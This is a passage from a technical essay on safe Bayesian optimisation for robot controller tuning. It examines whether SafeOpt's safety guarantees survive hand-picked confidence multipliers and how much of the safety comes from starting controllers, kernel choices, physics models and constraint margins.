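The simulations show that a constant β does not preserve SafeOpt's guarantee. SafeOpt had the right kernel, the right noise level, a valid Lipschitz constant and a safe start, but it still tested unsafe settings in more than a quarter of its runs on one function. One such function is enough, because the guarantee has to hold for every function of that norm. A paper therefore cannot cite the SafeOpt theorem as assurance for a robot that ran with β = 2, unless it gives a separate argument that 2 was large enough for that robot.

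These simulations can't show how often real robots would fail. Nobody knows the norms of the functions that describe a quadrotor or a pendulum, so it is unclear whether 10 is high or low for them. The results also depend on how the random functions are built. Fiedler and colleagues note that functions built from the kernel's basis tend to look bumpier than functions built in another common way, and seem to be harder for the intervals to contain. A controller's performance might vary more smoothly with its gains than these functions do, or it might drop sharply where the controller becomes unstable, which would be worse than anything in the simulation.

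The priors differ as well. The simulated GP had the correct length-scale, whereas robotics researchers often deliberately choose short ones, which make the kernel more cautious and can partly make up for a small β. The missing Lipschitz constant is another difference. These differences would shift the 3.95 per cent in different directions, so one cannot simply adjust it up or down to get a figure for hardware.

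### Caution needs its own evidence

One argument for using constants is that the algorithms still behave cautiously, and a robotics laboratory needs caution. Fiedler and colleagues largely accept this. They cite the reported successes of SafeOpt-type algorithms as evidence that a constant can be a useful heuristic, and conclude that in practice these algorithms yield "cautious behavior" but do not ensure hard safety constraints. Stenger and colleagues take a similar view in their review.

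The simulations partly support the reply. The safety limit lay just below each function's average value, so a sizeable part of the range was probably unsafe. If only a fifth of it was unsafe, and each run had 20 tests as in the paper's later comparisons, random picks would have stayed safe in about one run in 90. SafeOpt with β = 2 stayed safe in 96 runs out of 100. Testing only settings whose lower bound clears the limit is therefore much safer than ignoring the limit, even when the intervals are too narrow.

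But "cautious" here describes how the algorithm behaved on a particular set of functions with a particular prior. Unlike the theorem when its premises hold, a record of cautious behaviour does not cover functions that nobody has tested. The evidence therefore has to come from runs on similar systems, and showing that failures are rare takes many runs. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a laboratory would need 9 independent runs without a violation to rule out a failure rate as high as that of the worst simulated function, 75 to rule out the average rate of 3.95 per cent, and 299 to rule out 1 per cent. The 30 flights of the first quadrotor task count as one run for this purpose.

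Pooling results from many laboratories would give a larger sample, but the same β does not imply the same level of caution in each. The width of the interval depends on β times s, and s depends on the prior. A laboratory with β = 2 and a large prior standard deviation may be more careful than one with β = 3 and a small one. Stenger and colleagues describe a case in which Wischnewski and co-authors, who also used β = 2, reported safety violations and traced them to badly chosen GP parameters. Laboratories may also be less inclined to publish runs that ended in a crash, which would make the pooled record look safer than the experiments were.

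Fiedler and colleagues argue that choosing the constant β by trial and error, starting high and lowering it until the search makes progress, defeats the purpose of SafeOpt. The algorithm is for systems where even one violation is very damaging, so the safety requirement applies from the first experiment and rules out a tuning phase. Experience with an earlier robot avoids this problem only if the new robot's safety function and prior are similar enough, which is a further assumption that needs justification.

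Many laboratories, however, can tolerate an occasional failure. A small drone may survive a crash, or an experiment may just stop early. For these cases, Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that learn from crashes and can explore more aggressively, because they may find better settings. Stenger and colleagues also describe methods that allow a fixed number of violations during the search. If the only argument for SafeOpt with β = 2 is that it is cautious, it competes with these methods. A laboratory choosing between them would need to know how many violations each one causes on comparable hardware and how good the resulting controllers are, and it cannot get either number from the SafeOpt theorem.

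## How much safety comes from the starting controller?

SafeOpt loses its guarantee when β is hand-picked, so a run with no violations needs another explanation. The starting controller is an obvious candidate, because every robot described so far began with gains that already worked. A robot that starts out stable may remain stable whichever algorithm chooses the tests, as long as the search stays close to those gains. How much of the safety this explains depends mainly on how far the algorithm moves from them.

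### Where seeds come from

Engineers find many starting controllers by hand. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a survey of walking robots, designers normally tune the parameters of model-based controllers manually on the real machine. Somebody may therefore have done a fair amount of exploring without a Gaussian process before a safe-exploration run begins, and the violation count doesn't include any crashes during this tuning. In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Widmer, Kang and colleagues warn that such tuning can damage the hardware. They started their own four-legged robot with "roughly hand-tuned" gains, but don't say how many attempts these took or whether the robot fell.

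A physics model can move some of that risk off the robot. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* describes initial controllers as typically coming from a model of the system. *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a model this way for Cassie, a person-sized two-legged robot that needed gains for 310 combinations of walking speed and height. The search began with random gains, within bounds based on an earlier controller, and took about 8,000 trials in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On the real robot, the researchers kept the simulated gains and searched only for corrections to them and to the commanded speeds, with 10 experiments at each of three walking heights. Before the corrections, the robot tracked its commands less well than expected, but it could evidently walk, so the simulated gains were good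 enough for an initial controller.

The same simulation supplied the safety limit. Yang and his co-authors recorded which combinations of speed and height the simulated robot could sustain without falling, and picked the corners of a safe region by hand. They report no extremely unstable gaits in the real world. They used a constrained Bayesian optimiser that required a high predicted probability of staying in that region, so SafeOpt's theorem does not cover these 30 experiments.

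A starting controller from simulation is only as trustworthy as the simulator. Stenger and colleagues warn against fitting a controller too closely to simulated dynamics, and describe ways to test it in randomly varied simulations or against the worst plausible modelling errors.

Manufacturers' settings, such as the gains chosen by a built-in auto-tuner, could also be a natural starting point for a search. *Safe risk averse bayesian optimization for controller tuning* (Koenig, 2023) uses the auto-tuner built into a semiconductor-manufacturing motion system as a benchmark.

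It is unclear how common each source of starting controllers is. Stenger and colleagues list 16 hardware studies of safe exploration, including three from 2025 on semiconductor motion systems, miniature racing cars and an electric motor. In their tables, they sort the studies by application and type of problem, but not by where the starting controller came from.

### What else comes with a seed

A seed is a short list of numbers that work only inside a particular control system, and the search inherits that system. The robot that Widmer and colleagues tuned, a Unitree Go1, has a planner that computes paths for its body and feet. Another layer turns these paths into joint torques that respect friction limits. The final command to the motors is

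τ = τ* + k_p(x* − x) + k_d(ẋ* − ẋ)

where τ* is the planned torque, x and ẋ are the measured joint angles and speeds, and the stars mark their planned values. The search changes only the feedback gains k_p and k_d. These gains matter, because the planned torques alone failed to produce the desired motion, largely because the planner's model left out motor behaviour and joint friction. But they correct a plan that somebody has already designed for a walking robot.

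Most of the control system stayed fixed during the search on both robots. The gains tuned on the quadrotor were in a layer above the manufacturer's motor control, while those tuned on the Go1 were at the motor level, below the planner.

Engineers usually also restrict the range of the search. In a demonstration by Stenger and colleagues, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser tunes the controller of a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. All four gains can take only negative values, and one of them only values between −50 and −30. Choosing such a range takes a lot of knowledge about which controllers make sense. Engineers can sometimes calculate part of the range, for instance by excluding gains that fail an analytical stability test.

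The fixed layers and the restricted range would make almost any search safer, even one that ignored the safety limit. They often come from the same people and the same earlier work as the seed, so safety credited to the seed may be due to all three.

### How far one safe measurement reaches

The seed's own contribution to the certificates is easier to pin down. Suppose the prior mean and the safety limit are both zero, the prior standard deviation is κ, and one noise-free test of the seed gives the value v. If k is the correlation between the seed and another setting, the GP formulas reduce to

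μ = k·v and s = κ√(1 − k²)

at that setting. Its lower bound, μ − βs, meets the limit when

k / √(1 − k²) ≥ βκ / v.

For the Matérn 3/2 kernel, a common choice in safe Bayesian optimisation, the correlation at a distance of r length-scales is (1 + √3·r)·e^(−√3·r). This gives the following reach:

| βκ/v | Correlation needed | Reach from the seed, in length-scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
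| 2 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

Doubling v, the seed's distance inside the limit, extends reach as much as halving the multiplier β, for example from 4 to 2. Finding a better seed does this without narrowing the confidence intervals.

When the theorem applies, it limits how much a good seed can help. A function whose norm is at most B cannot exceed Bκ anywhere, so the seed's margin v is at most Bκ. Since the theorem's β is always at least B, the ratio βκ/v cannot fall below 1, and a single noise-free measurement cannot certify any setting more than 0.62 length-scales away, however good the seed is. If β is instead set to 2 by hand, the ratio can fall below 1. For a seed that scores four prior standard deviations above the limit, the ratio is 0.5, and the algorithm will certify settings farther away than the theorem could justify.

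Even 0.62 length-scales is a short distance compared with the search area in the first quadrotor task, which was 14 length-scales wide in each direction. A circle with a radius of 0.62 length-scales would cover about 0.6 per cent of that area. To go farther, the algorithm has to test new settings and build on the results.

Suppose the ratio is 2 and the algorithm tests the farthest setting it can reach, 0.32 length-scales from the seed. If this test also gives v, the algorithm can use the two measurements to certify another 0.34 length-scales in the same direction. If the test gives half of v, it can certify only another 0.13. The seed and its measurement are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot behaved with the new gains. Noise shortens all these distances, and if the seed is close to the limit, the algorithm may be unable to certify any new settings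 from one noisy test.

### The quadruped experiments

Widmer and colleagues tuned six feedback gains on the Go1, first for a trot and then for a crawl. They described each gait with five numbers, such as stride length and the timing of each leg, and added these to the GP's inputs so that measurements from the trot could inform the search for crawling gains.

The score penalised errors in the joint angles and also penalised the measured joint speeds, to discourage motor vibration. The safety constraint limited the joint-angle error at every moment of the test. The paper doesn't give this limit or say how close it was to the error at which the robot would have fallen, so "no violations" here means that the joints stayed near their planned angles.

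They report that the algorithm found good gains for both gaits in 50 learning steps. Their learning curve runs to about 100 steps, so this probably means 50 for each gait. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, which would make about 300 tests. No test violated the constraint. With the tuned gains, the robot tracked the planned motion much better and vibrated less.

This is a good record for a walking robot, but three independent runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent per run, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

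The algorithm was also a version of GoSafeOpt, not plain SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt alternates between testing certified gains and trying uncertified ones with a backup controller ready to take over. The authors set these phases to 10 and 5 steps, so up to about a third of the tests may have used uncertified gains. They don't report how often a backup took over on the robot. For the tests of uncertified gains, the backup controller is a more plausible source of safety than the starting controller or the confidence intervals.

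The paper's confidence multiplier is also unclear. The paper gives β = 16, and in its formula β multiplies the standard deviation directly. If the seed's measured value were one prior standard deviation above the limit, its reach with that multiplier would be only about 0.04 length-scales. However, some papers write β for the square of the multiplier, and 16 is the square of the 4 that Fiedler and colleagues list for the original GoSafeOpt. A multiplier of 4 would give a reach of 0.15 length-scales. The paper doesn't report the prior standard deviation or the seed's distance from the limit, which are needed to calculate the actual reach.

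Their simulations give better evidence of how much safety came from the starting controller, because they included GP-UCB, a standard Bayesian optimiser without safety constraints. The researchers deliberately weakened the simulated Go1, so that two legs delivered 73 per cent of the commanded torque and the other two 90 per cent, and added further disturbances to every joint. They report starting all experiments from safe, roughly hand-tuned gains. Over ten repeats, SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt and their contextual versions never broke the safety constraint. GP-UCB broke it in 4.7 per cent of its tests for the trot and 8 per cent for the crawl.

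So a safe starting controller was not enough to keep an unconstrained search safe, although more than nine-tenths of that search's tests were safe. This is presumably due partly to the planner and the range of gains, and partly to the optimiser, which learns to favour gains that track well. If the real robot had the same violation rates, an unconstrained search of 50 trotting and 50 crawling tests would break the limit about six times. The paper reports no such search on the real Go1, and the simulation used different length-scales and eight gains instead of six, so six is only a rough estimate of how many violations the safe algorithm may have prevented.

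### Safe regions on the far side of a gap

A seed also limits what the search can find, because the safe set grows outwards from it. Suppose a drone flies safely with low or high gains but oscillates dangerously with those in between. The lower bound falls with distance from the tested settings, so the algorithm would normally have to certify the dangerous gains as safe before the high ones, which valid confidence intervals prevent. With two or more gains, the search can go around the unsafe settings unless they block every safe route, for example by forming a band across the whole search area.

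Widmer and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that has two adjustable gains. After 150 tests, SafeOpt was still in the region around its starting point, while GoSafeOpt had found separate safe regions and come closer to the best gains.

This limitation reduces performance but not safety. In practice, the safest-looking seed may lie in the wrong region. An engineer who picks very gentle gains to get a large v could start the search where safe exploration can never reach a good controller. She can supply one seed for each region, but only if she already knows about the other regions. GoSafe can find them, but it relies on a backup controller to do so.

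### When a safe start stops being safe

After tuning, Widmer and colleagues pushed the Go1 and put socks on its feet to make it slip. With the tuned gains the robot coped, but with the initial gains it "tends to easily crash". The initial gains, which were set by hand, were therefore a valid seed for a robot walking undisturbed on a normal laboratory floor. If the search had started with the robot in socks, the theorem's assumption of a safe seed would have been false, and the robot might have fallen in its first experiment.

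The algorithm would not have corrected the mistake, because it initially sets every seed's lower bound on the safety constraint to zero and, like the simulated SafeOpt, never lowers a bound.

Contextual versions handle measurable changes by computing a separate safe set for each condition, such as the gait or the speed. The safety proof by Widmer and colleagues, like the extended theorem for the quadrotor, assumes a known safe setting for every condition that comes up. They explain that without this assumption, an adversary could choose a gait for which none of the starting gains were safe. They think the assumption usually holds in practice, because prior knowledge of the robot normally yields a conservative, stable controller.

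Data from other conditions can also supply the safe setting, and the same reach calculation applies. If only the condition changes, k is the correlation between the two conditions. The quadrotor's circle task had a length-scale of 0.25 m/s for speed. With a Matérn 3/2 kernel and a ratio of 2, one noise-free measurement would certify the same gains at speeds up to 0.08 m/s higher. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore had to raise the speed in stages and collect new data at each stage.

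If a bigger change leaves the model with no certified setting, the algorithm cannot generate one. Somebody who knows the robot has to name a safe setting, or the robot should not run under that condition. The named setting is a new seed, and all the doubts about the first seed apply to it too.

Unmeasured changes are harder to handle. A worn motor or a slippery patch of floor is not among the GP's inputs, so the model will still classify settings as safe based on data from before the change. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that detect such drift and delete outdated data, including one that researchers combined with safe exploration on a quadcopter. But this also removes the evidence that settings are safe. Unless some of the earlier data is still valid and can be kept, the search must restart from a setting that is still safe after the change.

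### Would a good seed have been enough?

The safety of the first experiment comes entirely from the starting controller. A laboratory that tested only this controller, even a hundred times, would have an excellent safety record but would learn only how noisy its measurements are.

A stronger version of the claim is that safety comes from the starting controller combined with small steps. Stenger and colleagues say that local optimisers, which make small changes to an initial guess, can avoid unstable controllers without a safety certificate. The Cassie experiments are consistent with this, since Yang and colleagues searched only for corrections to gains that already worked. If good gains are close to the starting ones, a local optimiser might have about as few failures as SafeOpt.

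But many small steps can take SafeOpt far from the starting controller. The quadrotor that crashed had also started from a working controller, and SafeOpt had extended its safe set to time constants twelve length-scales away. At that distance, the correlation under the Matérn 3/2 kernel is about 0.00000002, so the measurement of the starting controller contained practically no information about whether those settings were safe. Certifying any test that far out as safe therefore depends on the measurements made along the way and on the kernel that people chose to connect them.

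A run with distant tests could also stay safe without much help from the algorithm if the control system tolerates such a wide range of gains that almost any path from the seed would have been harmless. The simulated Go1 was partly like this, as its unconstrained search showed. To rule this out on a real robot, researchers would need to know where the unsafe settings are. The quadrotor papers don't show this, and neither do Widmer and his co-authors for the real Go1.

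## How much comes from kernels and physics models chosen by hand?

SafeOpt can get far from its starting controller in many small steps, and the GP's prior largely sets the size of each step. Much of that prior is a human judgement about how quickly performance changes with the gains. Some people also include a physics model or a simulator of the robot, so that the GP only has to learn that model's errors.

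### How kernel settings slow the search

According to Stenger and colleagues, safe Bayesian optimisation usually uses a Matérn 3/2 kernel with short length-scales. Both features make the algorithm more cautious. Short length-scales limit how far each certificate reaches, and the Matérn 3/2 kernel allows much rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel, which assumes the function is infinitely differentiable. The Matérn correlation therefore falls faster at short distances, dropping to 0.9 at 0.31 length-scales, compared with 0.46 for the squared exponential. A large prior standard deviation adds caution by widening the confidence interval wherever the robot has no data.

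The table shows the reach calculation for one noise-free test under several priors. In each case, the prior mean equals the safety limit, the starting gains score 10 units above that limit, and β is 2.

| Kernel | Length-scale | Prior standard deviation | Farthest gain certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.008 away |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.016 away |
| Squared exponential | 0.05 | 10 | 0.024 away |
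| Matérn 3/2 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.032 away |
| Squared exponential | 0.10 | 5 | 0.083 away |

The most lenient of these priors lets the same measurement certify gains about 11 times as far away as the most cautious one does.

Shorter length-scales are more cautious but require more experiments. Halving every length-scale roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to cover the same region with two gains, and multiplies it by 64 with six, as on the Go1. Researchers who only want a good controller and can tolerate failures along the way have a reason to choose longer length-scales. Stenger and colleagues report that pushing the GP towards longer length-scales has worked very well in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even with many parameters.

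### When a cautious kernel makes up for a small β

A cautious prior can make a constant β valid without anybody having proved it. This is because the theorem measures the unknown function relative to the kernel. Suppose an engineer multiplies the kernel's standard deviation by c, so that the new kernel is c²k. The robot behaves as before, so the function is the same. If it was h(a) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(a, aⱼ), she can write it with the new kernel by dividing every coefficient by c². Its squared norm is now

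Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢ/c²)(αⱼ/c²) · c² k(aᵢ, aⱼ) = (1/c²) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ)

which means that the norm has fallen by a factor of c. A function with a norm of 10, like those that Fiedler and his co-authors simulated, would have a norm of 2 under a prior standard deviation five times as large.

If measurements had no noise, the engineer could justify a multiplier of 2 simply by making c at least half the original norm.

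With noisy measurements she has to do more, because the noise part of the formula does not shrink with the norm. At δ = 0.01, it still contributes at least 3.03. To reduce it, she also has to enter a noise level c times the real one. The GP's predicted values then stay the same, every standard deviation becomes exactly c times as large, and the required multiplier is

β = (1/c) · [ B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) ]

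where B, K and σ have their original values. If she keeps β at 2, her intervals are the ones that the original prior would give with a multiplier of 2c. Inflating the prior in this way is just another way to choose a larger β.

For the invented drone with B = 2, the original formula requires a constant of at least 5.7 after the first flight. With c = 3 the requirement falls to 1.9, so a constant of 2 is valid. After a second flight, at the nearby pair of gains whose correlation with the first is 0.9, the requirement rises to 2.04 and the theorem no longer covers a constant of 2. A c of about 7.1 would cover any 30 flights, but it would nearly stop the search, because after a first flight that measured 15, the lower bound for the gains just flown would be only about 0.7, and the limit is zero.

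Some of the hardware runs with β = 2 may well have had valid confidence intervals throughout. If the prior's c was large enough for that, a proof would not have made the robot any safer. But the engineer can't check whether c is large enough without knowing B, the number she couldn't supply.

Shortening the length-scale is a less reliable substitute for a larger β. It can reduce the norm of a function that changes suddenly, but it can raise the norm of one that stays high over a wide area, because more separate kernel bumps are then needed to form the plateau. If a function lies one prior standard deviation above the prior mean at nine settings too far apart to be correlated, its norm is at least 3. A shorter length-scale is still a sensible precaution because each certificate then extends less far, but it could also raise the β that the theorem requires.

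### Where the numbers come from

Stenger and colleagues name eight safe-optimisation studies that fixed the GP's parameters in advance, including the quadrotor and Go1 experiments. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the algorithm often re-estimates these parameters as data come in, using maximum likelihood to choose the values that make the measurements so far most probable. With few measurements, the estimates can be poor and may contradict what engineers know, for instance by implying almost no noise or a huge amount.

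Poorly estimated kernel parameters usually waste some tests in an ordinary search, but in a safe search they can lead the algorithm to classify a dangerous setting as safe. The early data are also unrepresentative, because SafeOpt's first tests are close to the starting gains, where performance may hardly vary. A GP fitted to these data could easily end up with far too long a length-scale, the same error that brought violations back in the simulations by Fiedler and his co-authors.

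Fixing the parameters avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the values. The quadrotor researchers based theirs on how they expected the drone to perform. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear how to choose the values for a truly unknown function.

The noise level is easier to set, but an estimate from repeated tests of the starting controller can still be wrong, since the noise may depend on the gains. A controller close to instability could react much more strongly to small disturbances than the starting controller does, and the tests would then underestimate the noise where safety is most in doubt.

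As a compromise, the engineer can give the algorithm a plausible range for each parameter and let it estimate the value within that range. Stenger and colleagues recommend this as a starting point for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In a safe search, it would limit how far a length-scale could drift, but the theorem's δ would still not account for the chance that the estimate is wrong.

The prior mean also needs a deliberate choice. The quadrotor researchers cautiously set it to the safety limit, which is not the standard choice. The usual advice for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which Stenger and colleagues repeat, is to rescale the measurements to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and to use zero as the prior mean. In a safe search this could be disastrous. Suppose the first few tests, all near the seed, average 10 units above the safety limit with a standard deviation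 of 2. For every distant setting, the rescaled GP would predict 10 units above the limit, with a prior standard deviation of 2. With β = 2, the lower bound there would be 6 units above the limit, and the algorithm would certify the whole search area as safe from a few tests in one corner.

The review's one example of bad parameters leading to violations is a 2019 study of an autonomous race car by Wischnewski and co-authors. This is troubling because the study appears to have taken most of the usual precautions. Stenger and colleagues list it among the works with a Matérn 3/2 kernel and short length-scales, and among those with fixed parameters.

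They don't say how many violations there were, which parameter was wrong, or whether the violations happened on the car or in preparatory simulations, so the example can't provide a failure rate. It is also unclear whether the researchers were already using the cautious settings or adopted them afterwards. If they were already using them, the violations would be evidence that a short length-scale can still be too long. If they adopted them afterwards, the violations happened in the process of finding good parameters, and a report of no violations in the final runs would leave them out.

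Stenger and colleagues attribute the use of fixed parameters to this sensitivity. Fixing a parameter stops the data from changing it, but a value that is wrong at the start stays wrong for the whole run.

### Adding a learned error to a physics model

Besides how smoothly a robot's performance varies, engineers usually know Newton's laws, the robot's mass and roughly how its motors respond. SafeOpt makes little use of this physical knowledge because it models only the score of each setting. GP predictive control puts the knowledge directly into its model.

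It builds on model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly predicts the robot's motion a short time ahead, chooses the sequence of inputs that promises the best result within the constraints, applies the first input and then starts again. The predictions normally come from a nominal model, which is a physics-based model of the robot. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, add a GP that learns the nominal model's errors:

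x_next = f(x, u) + M·[g(x, u) + w]

Here x is the robot's current state, u is the input, x_next is the state one time step later, f is the nominal model, g is the unknown error and w is random noise. The matrix M specifies which parts of the state the error can affect. To train the GP, the researchers subtract the nominal model's prediction from what the robot actually did.

The GP also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The controller propagates this uncertainty along the planned path and tightens the constraints accordingly. For a car on a track, it plans as if the track were narrower wherever the predicted position is less certain.

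Their main test ran on hardware, with remote-controlled miniature race cars and a controller that chose new inputs every 20 milliseconds. The nominal model described the tyres and the motor. Because a car's position follows directly from its speed and heading, they used the GP to correct only the forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate. Choosing these quantities by hand left the GP much less to learn.

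The car first drove 20 laps with the nominal controller. It drove somewhat erratically and had several small collisions with the track boundaries. The researchers trained the GP on 325 data points from these laps, and the car then drove 20 more with the new controller.

| | Nominal controller | Controller with the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
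| Average error of one-step predictions | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Computations finished within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The paper describes the later laps as much more consistent and safe. It reports that the controller's caution helped to reduce collisions further, which is weaker than saying there were none, and it gives no collision count for either controller.

The comparison also used a weak baseline, since the paper describes the nominal model as "not well tuned". The nominal controller planned with the full width of the track, whereas the GP controller narrowed it. The improvement may therefore be due to the better predictions, the narrower track or both, and the paper credits both. It reports no run with the GP's predictions and the full track, and none with a carefully tuned physics model, which might have prevented many of the collisions without any learning.

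The nominal controller also missed its 20-millisecond deadline in almost a quarter of its computations, mainly because it often had to replan drastically. Late commands could have contributed to the erratic driving, although the missed deadlines probably resulted from the poor model.

The GP gave no protection during the first 20 laps, because it did not exist yet. The physics model was good enough to keep the car going while it collected data, and the collisions did little harm because the car was small. On a full-size car, the same procedure would need a much better physics model or some other protection during those laps.

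In a simulation in the same paper, the GP's uncertainty mattered from the start. An underwater vehicle had to change its pitch angle without letting it fall more than 10 degrees below the target. The GP began with no real data, so its predictions were uncertain and the controller kept a margin from the limit. A controller that used only a linear model, with no allowance for uncertainty, broke the limit during both upward changes in pitch. Here too, some of the safety came from the hand-set prior, because the kernel's length-scales and variances were chosen in advance and determined the size of the first margins.

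### From the race car to a formal guarantee

Hewing and colleagues say they used fast approximations in their controller "at the cost of strict guarantees", because the rigorous alternatives are very conservative and slow to compute.

The controller approximates the distribution of the car's possible positions as Gaussian at every step, although it is no longer Gaussian after one uncertain step. It also propagates the uncertainty as if the equations of motion were linear around the predicted path. To save time, it summarises the 325 data points with 10 points placed along the previous plan, and it computes the uncertainties from that plan instead of the new one. It leaves out the GP's correction to the sideways speed because that speed was difficult to estimate.

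The safety margin is small as well. The controller plans 30 steps ahead, or 0.6 seconds, but narrows the track for only the first 20, by one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. By the paper's own formula, this ensures only a 39 per cent probability of staying on the track at a given step, even if the Gaussian assumption is right. The formula is pessimistic, and the probability would be about 84 per cent if the planned path reached the edge of the narrowed track and the track were nearly straight. The controller also corrects its plan 50 times a second, so these figures don't predict how often the car would crash. But both are well below the 99 per cent that corresponds to a δ of 0.01.

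The probability also applies to a single time step, whereas SafeOpt's theorem covers a whole run. An average lap with the GP controller takes about 480 time steps. If violations at different steps were independent, a 99.9 per cent probability of safety at each step would leave a 38 per cent chance of at least one violation per lap.

Some of these simplifications have persisted. In *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems*, Valenti and Notarstefano (2026) describe a robot that learns how another robot steers and predicts its path to avoid it. They tested the method in simulation and on hardware in an indoor arena. Their controller still treats the predicted positions as Gaussian and propagates the uncertainty with linearised equations. It keeps the kernel parameters fixed after an initial training phase and strictly enforces the safety distance only at the first predicted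 step. At later steps, it penalises smaller distances but allows them.

They also assume that the robot knows the other robot's equations of motion. In the simulations the other robot is a small car, but they model it as a vehicle that can turn on the spot, because this gives the equations a convenient form. The GP then learns a steering policy for this simplified vehicle. The method may work well in practice, but its safety depends partly on how much the difference between the car and the simplified model matters, and the GP's uncertainty may not fully reflect that difference.

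### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can also supply the prior mean for Bayesian optimisation. The GP then starts from the simulated score for every setting and learns the difference between simulation and reality. If the simulator is good, this difference is small and smooth, and the search needs fewer tests.

A physics model can also lead SafeOpt to certify settings that nobody has tested. Suppose a simulator predicts a safety value of 15 for the invented drone at a distant pair of gains, and the engineer trusts it enough to give its error a standard deviation of 5. With β set to 2 by hand, the lower bound is 5, so SafeOpt would certify these gains before the drone had flown. If the real drone oscillates there and the true value is −5, the engineer would find out only by flying it with those gains. The simulator's error would be 20, or four standard deviations, so the error function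 would have a norm of at least 4. The theorem would then have required a β above 4, and SafeOpt would have rejected the gains.

The engineer can protect herself by trusting the simulator less. If she sets the standard deviation of its error to 10, the lower bound falls to −5 and the algorithm has to explore outwards from the seed as usual. But she loses much of the speed the simulator offered. To choose this standard deviation well, she has to know how wrong the simulator could be where nobody has checked it.

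So far this is mostly a risk for future work. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three report a prior mean other than zero or a constant. Pautrat and co-authors (2018), who tuned a six-legged robot, addressed the danger by building several prior means from simulations with different parameters and letting the algorithm choose among them. Culha and co-authors (2020) took the prior mean for one soft walking robot from experiments on a slightly different one, and Tang and co-authors (2022) used a quadratic function as the prior mean when calibrating an engine.

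Other researchers have used simulations to design the kernel, so that two controllers count as similar if they behave similarly in simulation. In one case this reduced the search from 50 parameters to 2. If such a kernel were used for safe search, a safe test of one controller could lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe one that behaves like it in simulation but not on the robot.

*MAP2* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent hardware test of a wrong physics model, and it used a one-tenth-scale racing car. An older controller, MAP, chooses the steering angle from a table computed by simulating the car with a measured tyre model. MAP2 uses the same table but adds a GP that corrects the steering angle and a predictive controller that plans ahead within the track boundaries.

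The researchers computed the table for one type of tyre and then fitted the car with another. They retrained the GP on driving data from the new tyres but left the table unchanged. At 75 per cent of the speed calculated for perfect tracking, the older controller crashed into the wall, while MAP2 completed its ten laps. At 70 per cent both controllers finished, and MAP2's average distance from the intended path was 24 per cent smaller.

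Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the GP prevented a crash caused by the bad simulation. MAP also crashed at 75 per cent speed on one of the two tracks when the table matched the tyres, so the wrong table may not have caused the crash. When the table matched the tyres, MAP2 completed all its tests without the GP, which suggests that the predictive controller was enough to prevent that crash. A simple geometric controller with no tyre model also finished at 75 per cent speed on both tracks.

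The GP did improve accuracy. On the track where MAP had crashed with matching tyres, it reduced MAP2's average distance from the path by 26 per cent at the highest speed, although MAP2 was slightly less accurate with the GP at the lowest speed on the other track. But Huang and colleagues use the GP's predicted correction and ignore its uncertainty, so the car does not drive more cautiously where the GP has little data. The GP also needed driving data from the new tyres before it could correct for them. Until then, the car relied on the wrong table and the rest of its control system.

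## What do constraint margins, backup controllers, emergency stops and supervisors add?

A robot may avoid damage even when the starting controller, the kernel and the physics model fail to keep it from trying a bad setting. The constraint limit may be well short of the point where damage begins, or a backup controller may take over during the experiment. If neither helps, a person or an automatic function may stop the robot.

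### Limits set short of damage

A constraint margin makes some violations harmless. Suppose damage to the invented drone begins m units below the safety limit, at g(a) = −m. SafeOpt tests a setting only if μ − βs ≥ 0, so a tested setting can do damage only if its true value lies more than βs + m below the prediction. Measured in standard deviations, that is an error of more than

β + m/s

so the margin protects the drone from damage in the same way as a larger multiplier would. With β = 2 and a margin of 10 noise units, the effective multiplier at the nearby pair of gains, where s is 4.45, is about 4.2.

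A large enough margin can restore a guarantee that a hand-picked β has lost, but only against damage, not against violations. The calculated multiplier for this drone was 5.7 with B = 2, so the margin would have to be at least 3.7s at every setting tested. At the nearby pair this is about 16.5 units, more than the 15 units by which the first flight cleared the limit. The engineer also needs B to do this calculation.

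Margins slow the search down. If the engineer moves both the limit and the prior mean 10 units towards the seed, a seed that cleared the limit by 15 units now clears it by only 5. With the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the distance from the seed within which one noise-free test can certify points as safe then falls from 0.48 length-scales to 0.15.

Margins also work poorly where a controller suddenly becomes unstable. The engineer sets the margin in units of the safety value, but the algorithm adjusts the gains, and near instability a tiny change in gains may use up the whole margin. A margin on the wrong quantity gives no protection, as the early quadrotor crash suggests.

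Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, used a margin on a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda that had to follow a path past a wall. They represented the wall by a rectangular outline and required the end of the arm to stay outside a buffer zone around it. They report no violations in three runs of 50 experiments each, so the arm never entered the zone. But they don't give the zone's width, so a violation could have meant coming within a millimetre of the wall or within ten centimetres.

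In another experiment, the height limits left no margin before damage. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, required a quadrotor to stay between 0 and 2.8 metres, the heights of the floor and the ceiling. They built caution into the physics model instead, by assuming that unknown forces could push the drone the wrong way.

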